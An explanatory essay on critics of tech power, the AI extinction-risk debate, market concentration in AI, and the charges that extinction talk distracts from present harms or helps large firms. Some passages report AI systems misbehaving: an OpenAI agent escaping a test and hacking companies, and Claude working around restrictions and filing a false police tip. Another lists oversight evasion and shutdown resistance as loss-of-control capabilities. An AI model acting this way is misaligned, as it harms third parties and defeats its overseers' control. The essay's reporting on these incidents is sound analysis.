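# Critics of Tech Power and the Debate over AI Extinction Risk

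## Who the critics are and what they mean by tech power

In the debate over artificial intelligence, critics of tech power are lawyers, officials and researchers who think the main danger of AI is the power of the companies that build it. They became widely known in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the same time, a different worry was spreading, that AI might one day kill everyone. A person can hold both views, but the two camps compete for the same governments' attention, and many of the critics think talk of extinction does damage by distracting from present harms or by helping the largest companies.

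Existential risk, in this debate, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign for measures against catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. Insiders quote their estimates of existential risk as a "p(doom)". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the term is shorthand for a best guess at the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, and there is no scientific way to calculate the odds.

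The critics take their vocabulary from economics and law. Concentration means that a few firms control a market or an input such as chips, cloud computing or data. Antitrust law, which most countries call competition law, forbids companies to monopolise a market by shutting out rivals, to fix prices together, or to merge in ways that weaken competition. The name comes from the "trusts" of the Standard Oil era. The legal scholar Lina Khan told Krugman (2026), in *Lina Khan on AI and More*, that these trusts rolled many enterprises up under one financial control. An agreement among AI companies to slow down might break antitrust law, which led to a dispute in 2026 over an antitrust waiver, a legal permission for such an agreement. Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry shapes the rules or regulators to serve its own interests.

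### Two groups, with friends in common

Antitrust reformers want competition law used against concentrated private power, not only against high prices. The best known is Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. The FTC is the US agency that enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. This group also includes the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, and the AI Now Institute, a policy research group founded in 2017.

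AI ethics critics focus on harms that AI already does, and they doubt or reject claims of superintelligence. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender are the central figures. An antitrust reformer can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still think that today's companies should not be the ones managing that risk. Bender's position is much harder to reconcile with the belief that AI might cause a catastrophe.

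The groups overlap enough that outsiders treat them as one. AI Now's 2023 report devotes a long box to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper on large language models by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues. After the paper, Google forced out Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team. The people who wrote the AI Now report had just come from advising Khan's office at the FTC. The AI Now Institute later hosted Khan at the launch of *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. These ties don't show that the critics all agree about extinction.

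### AI Now's account

The phrase "tech power" owes a good deal to Kak and Myers West (2023), in *2023 Landscape*, a report with the subtitle *Confronting Tech Power*. Their central claim is that AI as now built depends on resources that a handful of firms own. They mean chiefly Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, and they credit these firms with three advantages:

- **Data.** Firms that watch the most behaviour, through search, shopping or social media, have an edge in building consumer AI products, and they buy other companies to widen it.
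- **Computing power.** Training and running large models takes scarce chips, data centres and a small pool of skilled workers. Only a few companies own the infrastructure. Start-ups rent it, which is why Kak and Myers West call them "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech".
- **Geopolitical standing.** Talk of a race with China recasts these firms as strategic assets that the state should support and never restrain.

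These advantages reinforce one another. Data and reach bring in the money that pays for data centres and acquisitions. Rivals rent computing power from the firms that own the data centres, and many hope those firms will buy them. Size then makes a firm a plausible national champion, and that status attracts public resources and wards off rules that might have limited its data collection. Kak and Myers West give an example in which an advantage in data protected a position in models: Microsoft threatened to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers who were building potential competitors to OpenAI's GPT-4.

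Kak and Myers West set out four strategic priorities. The first is to put the burden on companies to show that they are not doing harm, instead of on regulators or the public to prove that they are. They compare this with the rules for food, medicine and, after repeated crises, finance. They also want outright bans on some uses, such as software that claims to read workers' emotions. The second priority is to stop treating privacy and competition as separate subjects. They argue that Google's Privacy Sandbox limits what other companies can learn about users while strengthening Google's own ability to collect data, so it improves privacy on paper but harms competition.

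The third is to notice when industry strips a policy of its substance. When cities began to ban facial recognition, Microsoft supported a Washington state law that required audits and consultation instead of banning police use. Kak and Myers West distrust audits as a main remedy for the same reason. Finally, they want campaigners to look beyond legislation to union organising and shareholder pressure. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, an order of nuns, used shareholder proposals to press Microsoft on sales of facial recognition to governments.

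*Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's 2025 report, kept this diagnosis but made market power one part of a larger complaint about employers who use AI to monitor and devalue work, governments that use it to cut services, and data centres that take up the energy supply. One chapter treats the idea of artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across the board, as a story that suits the companies claiming to build it. The proposed remedies shifted towards labour organising and a "zero trust" policy under which AI companies never evaluate themselves. The report also called the AI boom a bubble, but the argument about concentration does not depend on that forecast.

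Two years after the 2023 report, the institute wrote that the list of key players had hardly changed. It named Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, but three of those six are not on the 2023 report's list of Big Tech firms. The institute adds in brackets that Microsoft backs OpenAI and that Amazon and Google back Anthropic. Its claim that little had changed depends heavily on those ties.

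### The Open Markets remedies

AI Now's priorities are mostly about strategy. The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), published that November, is closer to a list of orders a regulator could issue. It recommends using existing law first and writing new law only where strictly necessary, and it asks for five things:

- a ban on discrimination by "gatekeeper" platforms, the ones other businesses must go through to reach customers, in delivering essential services;
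- treatment of cloud computing as essential infrastructure, with regulation as a public utility and with its ownership separated from the largest gatekeepers;
- a public-interest regime for access to the data that large platforms collect while providing essential services;
- aggressive enforcement of copyright against those platforms;
- the reversal of mergers, investments and partnerships through which they seek to control AI development, and a block on similar deals in future.

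The cloud proposal is the most radical, and it combines two remedies. Utility regulation leaves the owner in place but controls the terms of service so that every customer is treated fairly. Separation stops a company that rents out computing power from also selling an AI model, so it no longer has a model of its own to favour. Khan makes a version of the argument for separation in the interview with Krugman. She adds that cloud owners earn more when models waste computing power, so they have little incentive to make models efficient.

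### What Khan's FTC did

In *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, a May essay in the New York Times, Khan (2023) argued that a few businesses control the raw materials of AI and could use that control to pick winners among the firms that depend on them. As precedents for regulation, she cited IBM, which began selling software separately from its machines under antitrust scrutiny in the late 1960s, and AT&T, which the government required to open its patents. She wrote that both changes set off decades of growth.

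The agency then mostly studied concentration in AI. In January 2024 it used section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it demand information from companies without any law enforcement purpose, to question five firms about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. That July, *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) gave the shared view of the EU, UK and US competition authorities. It named three risks: concentrated control of key inputs, the extension of existing market power into AI, and partnerships that let large firms co-opt challengers. In response, it set out three non-binding principles: fair dealing, interoperability and choice.

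The FTC's staff report on the partnerships, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), came out in January 2025, in the last days of Khan's term. It is the best evidence the antitrust reformers have on how these deals work, but both critics and admirers tend to overstate what it shows. Staff wrote that the report does not judge anyone's conduct to be illegal and is not a formal economic analysis. Its warnings are hedged with "could" and "might". Commissioner Ferguson dissented in part, and one other commissioner joined him (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

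The FTC's enforcement record on AI is shorter. In a July 2024 speech to start-up founders, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2024) cited one competition suit over an input to AI, which challenged the chip company Nvidia's purchase of Arm, whose designs Nvidia's competitors rely on. The deal failed. In September 2024 the agency announced Operation AI Comply, a set of cases against five companies, including DoNotPay and the writing tool Rytr. Nextgov's *FTC takes action against 5 AI companies under new initiative* (2024) quotes Khan as saying that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". But these were all consumer protection cases alleging deception or unfairness, as the law firm Davis Polk (2024) noted. The agency studied the technology giants' AI partnerships, but the five companies it sued were small firms, and the cases concerned their advertising.

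In 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page investigative letter. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, treated the letter as overreach in *Keep the FTC's Hands off Artificial Intelligence*. Khan told Krugman that other investigations were under way, prompted by complaints about Nvidia and the large cloud firms.

Khan's 2023 essay neither affirms nor dismisses the risk of extinction. Fortune (2023) introduced it with the magazine's own claim that concentration is a "much more immediate risk" than AI overpowering its creators. Khan does appear to have given a p(doom) estimate of about 15 percent, according to a table on Sizzltek Wiki copied from Wikipedia. The same table lists 10 to 25 percent for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Khan's figure is second-hand and comes with no definition of doom, so it is weak evidence. If it is even roughly right, though, the most prominent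 antitrust reformer in the United States thinks AI catastrophe is quite possible, and her criticism of the industry does not depend on denying it.

### Is AI in fact concentrated?

Khan and the FTC staff both describe the AI industry as a "stack", with chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, then models, then the applications people use. The critics' case is strong for chips and cloud computing but much weaker for models.

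**Chips.** Nvidia designs the processors that many AI developers use, and its software platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips. Developers who want to change chips may therefore have to change software too. The FTC staff report cites Nvidia's estimate that four million developers were using CUDA in May 2023. Nvidia and its competitor AMD outsource manufacturing to companies like TSMC in Taiwan. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have designed their own AI chips, which compete with Nvidia's but also strengthen the three companies' cloud businesses, because customers could use each company's chips only by renting them through its cloud.

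**Cloud.** The same three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are the largest cloud providers. Antitrust reformers argue that new AI developers depend on these incumbents' machines and money. This is their reply to the objection that the market must be open because OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without being technology giants when the boom began. FTC staff compiled publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and of $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. The contracts required the developers to spend a large portion of that money on the investor's cloud. They also gave the investors equity, some rights of consultation or control, and access to technical and financial information that could help them build competing products. Switching to another provider could be costly.

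This establishes dependence as of late 2024, but the evidence for control is thinner. Anthropic took money from two rival cloud companies, which suggests it had some bargaining power. Capital is probably the weakest of the three ties. According to AI Now's own 2025 report, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and companies valued that highly can raise money elsewhere. The UK's competition authority opened inquiries into both of Anthropic's partnerships and then closed them.

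The best evidence against the critics is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gave Meta's open Llama 2 a score of 39.9 on a composite of four tests, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models took until July 2024 to close that gap. For the first part of 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi's price at its October launch was half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

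It is hard to charge a monopoly price for something that a competitor will give away in three months. The leading companies can still charge for the newest abilities, and the newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks, so open models are always catching up. It counts only four substantive providers of closed models. Open models have far more providers, but their adoption is also concentrated.

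Khan has welcomed open-weight models since 2024, with reservations. In her speech to founders she warned that a company may keep its models open until it has locked in users and then close them, that licences can forbid real competition, and that criminals can use open models for fraud and abuse. AI Now is more sceptical. Kak and Myers West argued in 2023 that publishing a model does not reduce the need for vast computing power. This still holds in part, since someone who downloads Kimi needs chips to run it, but they no longer depend on the model's owner and can choose whose chips to rent. The 2023 report's summary, "There is no AI without Big Tech", is therefore less accurate in late 2026 than it was when published.

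**Applications.** Start-ups can enter this layer easily but struggle to reach customers. Khan told Krugman that most people use AI models through products owned by Microsoft, Apple or Google, and that Google has used Chrome and its search engine to give its own AI services a lead. The court cases over Google's search monopoly offer some support for this. When the US government asked the court to force Google to sell Chrome, OpenAI offered to buy it. The AI Now Institute takes that as proof that AI start-ups cannot reach the public without Big Tech's infrastructure. That is too strong, since ChatGPT found its first audience without OpenAI owning a browser, but the offer suggests that OpenAI thought distribution was worth paying for.

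## The charge that extinction talk distracts from present harms

If the power of a few companies is the main danger of AI, then time a government spends on extinction is time it does not spend on those companies. This is the distraction charge, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention, policy or blame away from present harms. As an argument it has three premises:

1. Political attention is limited.
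2. Talk of extinction draws that attention away from present harms.
3. Present harms deserve the attention more, because they are certain and extinction is speculative.

The charge holds only if talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms such as biased software. Political attention is limited, as hardly anyone disputes, but the share that goes to AI isn't fixed. A scare about extinction could instead take time away from farm subsidies and bring more scrutiny to everything AI companies do.

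Critics also use "attention" to mean three different things: what the public worries about, what legislators and regulators work on, and who gets blamed. Blame moves from a company to a machine when people say that an AI "went rogue".

### From the pause letter to *The AI Con*

The charge became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and the paper's listed authors, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, objected. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that these were "overshadowed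 by fearmongering and AI hype". *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the summary on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations". The four wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Mitchell also said, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's narrative benefited the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege" some people don't have. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

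Bender's criticism went beyond priorities. She wrote on Twitter that the risks were about power concentrated in the hands of people, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural ecosystem, and had never been about AI being too powerful. Better models could persuade someone who merely thinks extinction is unlikely, but they don't obviously count against Bender's objection that "too powerful" is the wrong description of the problem.

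In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research, made this argument to general readers, citing harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. Their 2025 book *The AI Con* treats "AI" as a marketing term for many kinds of automation. It also argues that people who promise superintelligence will save humanity and people who fear it will kill us share the mistaken assumption that it is coming, so warnings about it also help to advertise it.

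In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the assumption to what they call the TESCREAL bundle, a set of overlapping movements concerned with enhancing humanity and securing its far future. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and motivate much of the race to build artificial general intelligence. They use the bundle to explain why the same people promise utopia and warn of apocalypse. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru summarized the view as a belief that the machine god will bring utopia if the good guys control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. She recalled that when she asked Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, he answered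 that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

Explaining why people came to hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. The 2024 paper also makes a better argument, based on engineering, that does not depend on anyone's ideology. A system meant to do everything has no defined scope, so engineers cannot say what it should be tested for. Gebru and Torres prefer systems built for specific tasks. Gebru still held this position in an October 2026 interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁*, where she objected to the phrase "slow down AI" because it implies that only one road exists.

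Writers on tech power focus less on ideology and more on business. The Open Markets Institute's 2023 report has a section headed "Diversion and distraction". An article in The Nation called the shift to existential threats a "sleight-of-hand trick" and a marketing strategy, and described the real threat as an industry that controls the technology ecosystem and lobbies to keep states out of it.

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown, citing existential risk, and the charge came back in two rather different forms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, sets aside the question of whether the executives are sincere. Whatever they believe, she writes, such talk is a "highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". This is an improvement on the 2023 versions, since the charge no longer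 depends on reading anyone's mind. (The left did not speak with one voice. On the same day The Nation published Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.)

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a narrower charge. In a remark reproduced in AI Now's *Related Press*, she told CNN Business that scientific claims must be falsifiable. In WIRED that November, according to the summary in AI Now's *Too Big to Fire?*, she separated real safety concerns from unsubstantiated extinction claims and pointed to established methods of risk assessment. Unlike Bender, Khlaaf does not rule out the whole subject of dangerously powerful AI. She asks for the kind of evidence engineers would expect for a power station.

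### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test of whether talk of extinction displaces other worries. Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Treatment groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines on a single topic, either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone would not differ between groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

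The extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If extinction talk distracts from present harms, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen at the same time. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on those ratings, compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so they corrected their significance tests for multiple comparisons.

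| Rating of immediate risks | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18, significant (first study) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction (second study) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42, borderline after correction, p = 0.051 (second study) | +0.11, not significant |

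Only the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact fits the charge. That fall would matter if it were real, but it did not appear in the third study. The third study had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one picked at random. These participants also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or job losses. But five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and on a ten-point version of the capability question, even the effect on existential concern was not significant after correction. Participants also did not have to choose between risks and could rate them all as serious. The data support roughly what Hoes says in a University of Zurich summary, that discussion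 of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

A message test with 1,063 respondents supports the same conclusion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, and they argue that extinction messages have failed to mobilise people for long. They work for campaign and policy groups that want to know which messages work, so they had no obvious reason to understate the effect of extinction messages. If extinction talk has so little effect on the public, it is unlikely to have drawn much attention away from other concerns.

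### The policy agenda

None of this is evidence about what legislators do. A minister can drop a bill on workplace surveillance to prepare for a summit on superintelligence even if voters' worries don't change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, says that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

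In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divided the charge into four supposed effects of extinction talk: it raises hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. They looked for evidence of these effects and found little for any of them. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and that executives in tobacco and energy dominated debates about their own industries by playing risks down.

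Their most useful evidence is on legislation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. The work of Khan's FTC fits this too, since the agency opened its inquiry into OpenAI in 2023 and sued companies over deceptive AI products in 2024, when talk of extinction was already widespread. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The Lords did not rule out catastrophe, however.

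These examples are not a systematic count. A bill that the governor vetoes still takes up months of hearings and lobbying, and nobody can observe what the same people would otherwise have done with that time. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias and toxicity from training data may matter a lot for present harms and do nothing against extinction. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their finding that companies seldom frame the debate around future risks is out of date, given what three chief executives said in September 2026.

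That month provides the critics' best case. After weeks of warnings about extinction, the White House and the AI companies agreed on 29 September to a set of voluntary safety standards. Gebru called the event a performance in the interview with The Paper, and in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) she called the outcome regulatory capture. But the warnings were a distraction only if they displaced something, and it is not clear that this White House would otherwise have acted on data centres or copyright. Some of Lennard's own evidence also counts against the charge. She writes that opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines when the executives spoke, and that growth came during three years of constant talk about extinction. Her worry that the warnings will now blunt this opposition is a forecast, which may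 prove right.

### Blame

One concrete case bears on the version of the charge about blame. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent had broken out of what was supposed to be a controlled test and hacked into several other companies, Democracy Now! reported. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with superintelligence, called the incident "GPT's first felony" in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) and said the AIs had acted on their own initiative.

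In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Khlaaf says OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident. She says these models have no autonomy or intent, and that talking as if they do lets the company escape responsibility and makes its product look unstoppable. Gebru says more specifically that OpenAI trained models to exploit vulnerabilities and tested them without properly isolating them from the internet, and that the models did what they were trained to do.

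Khlaaf and Gebru are surely right about who is responsible, but Soares's reading doesn't excuse OpenAI either. The common law holds a tiger's keeper liable for the harm it does, even without proof of carelessness, precisely because tigers act on their own. If courts treated AI agents the same way, a company that called its model uncontrollable would strengthen the case for its own liability. Experiments are needed to test whether the rogue-AI story makes readers or officials blame companies less. According to the review of research on anthropomorphism, such framing can obscure the human decisions behind a system, but its specific causal role needs more study.

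### Is AI capable enough to be dangerous?

The remaining premise is that present harms deserve more attention because extinction is speculative. Critics defend it in part by arguing that the technology works too poorly to be dangerous in the way safety advocates fear. Gebru told The Paper in October 2026 that language models are still "stochastic parrots", which repeat without understanding, and that recent additions have not changed the underlying mechanism. Her example was a US military system that wrongly reported nuclear material on a merchant ship. A crew was preparing to board the ship when an officer discovered that an AI had written the report.

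The example shows that models are unreliable, but it doesn't support the claim that they are weak, which is no longer tenable by late 2026. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, verified one of them, a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Gebru says she gives no credence to people from AI companies until they publish work that others can examine. A machine-checked proof meets that demand better than most science does. How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do, whether or not it "understands" the problems it solves.

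AI systems' skill at mathematics does not show whether people will lose control of them, though. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios describes it, said that today's systems are not capable of causing such a loss of control. They would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This list partly meets Khlaaf's demand for falsifiable claims, because researchers can test for each of those abilities even though they cannot run a trial of human extinction.

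Two documents from October 2026 give evidence of how capable AI models are. Anthropic reported that its model Claude, during evaluations and internal use, had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Later that month METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

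Gebru had already questioned METR's independence over an earlier assessment. She said that METR shares funders with the industry, including Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and that its staff move in the same social circles. The concern is reasonable, but the October review was not especially lenient. Its reassurance is also temporary, because if the risk is low due to limited ability, the risk will rise as ability improves.

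This is why calling extinction risk "speculative" is a weaker objection than the critics think. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial that told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle doesn't determine how much attention extinction should get, and a person could use it to justify worrying about almost anything. Together with the October evidence, though, it is enough to show that extinction should get some. The choice between working on extinction risk and working on present harms may also be less stark than it seems. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If so, work on present harms is partly work on extinction.

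Critics reply that incidents like Anthropic's are ordinary negligence, and they have a good case. In one July case, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and nobody detected and reported it for two months. Khlaaf said of the Hugging Face hack that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this". But poor isolation explains how a model got out, not why it tried, and Gebru's explanation that OpenAI had trained its models to hack doesn't easily explain a false murder tip. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Story of AI Might Be This* argues that companies have had every incentive since 2022 to stop chatbots from harming users and have hired many researchers to do it, but still fail because getting AI to do reliably what people want is an unsolved scientific problem. That problem and negligence can both contribute to the same incident.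 Negligence is also worrying, because the companies that failed to isolate these tests will run the next ones with stronger models.

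## The charge that extinction talk helps the largest companies

The entrenchment charge is the claim that talk of existential risk helps the largest AI companies keep or extend their market power. Someone who rejects the distraction charge can accept this one, because a warning can make money for the company that gives it without affecting the public's other worries.

The charge also doesn't require anyone to be lying. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard example in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the charge against Amodei in this form. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but describes Amodei's plan for slowing AI as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic".

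Critics describe four routes from warnings to market power:

- **Advertising.** A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers and investors that it is powerful.
- **Costly rules.** Fear leads to regulation that large companies can afford and small ones can't.
- **Voluntary pledges.** Companies offer promises, which then take the place of binding law and liability.
- **Agreements between competitors.** Safety becomes a reason to let rivals cooperate in ways antitrust law would normally forbid.

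### Danger as advertising

The blogger Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that "it is called 'existential risk'". Trent was responding to Amodei's warning in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A customer could read that warning as a sign of how good the agents have become. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and Karpf remarks that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. The company went public in November in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

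The share sale shows that the warnings did not deter investors, but it does not show that they helped. Showing that would require comparing companies that warn with similar companies that don't. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly dissented from the calls to slow down, and his company has plenty of buyers.

Frightening the government can also hurt a company. On 10 June 2026, Axios reported Amodei's call for mandatory testing of advanced models and predicted that critics would call it a marketing ploy. Two days later the Secretary of Commerce sent Anthropic a one-page letter. According to *The Captured Exception*, an essay on government by decree, the company saw no way to comply except to shut down worldwide access to two models it had released that week. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, counts twenty days before they returned. It isn't clear how much Amodei's warnings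 had to do with the letter, but nearly three weeks without its best products is a lot to lose for publicity. Of the four routes, this one has the least evidence.

### Costly rules

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. He added that the rules should not burden smaller companies. Critics saw this as a market leader asking the government to make it harder for competitors to catch up.

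Economists call this mechanism "raising rivals' costs". A company can benefit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. For example, a hypothetical safety law that cost every developer $20 million a year could help the largest companies in this way, but it would be less likely to do so if it exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
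|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $100 million | 20% | 0 |

The size threshold removes the smallest company's burden, but the $600 million company still pays about eighty times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. However, a company that trains frontier models has to raise billions for chips whatever its revenue, so $20 million is unlikely to stop it. Laws such as California's SB 53 already use thresholds of this kind. Amodei supports lighter treatment for small firms, and Lawfare notes that he repeatedly asks legislators to spare companies not working at the frontier. In a post on X, he called the equation of regulation with regulatory capture "overly simplified", since many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

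Thresholds don't answer an argument made by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they criticise "nonproliferation" policies, which try to make AI safe by limiting who can build or obtain powerful models. They argue that such policies concentrate power in the few organisations that keep access and create single points of failure. This argument doesn't depend on what Altman or Amodei wants. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to misuse, partly by giving defenders good tools.

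Their argument matters most for open-weight models, which are now the main competitive pressure on the leading companies. A small developer can raise money to pay for tests, but no developer of open-weight models can comply with a law that requires it to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Whether such a rule would be justified depends on how dangerous the models are. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger is manageable without it, and many AI safety advocates disagree.

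So far this has not happened in the United States. Congress never created the licensing agency Altman proposed, and open-weight models have moved closer to the best closed ones since his proposal. This risk is a good reason to check the details of any safety law, especially its requirements for open-weight developers, but it does not explain the market power that the largest companies have today.

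### Voluntary pledges

*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarises the three steps Amodei proposed in his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would let outside evaluators work in their offices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to bring in authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, offering evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they find. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI within a day.

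Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and backs the requirement with large fines. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside the company's engineers and does the same work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job at the company. His prediction is based on incentives, and the evaluators' right to publish offers some protection against them, but Anthropic granted that right voluntarily and could presumably take it back.

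The voluntary standards of 29 September are formally called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Under the first deadlines, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards are settled.

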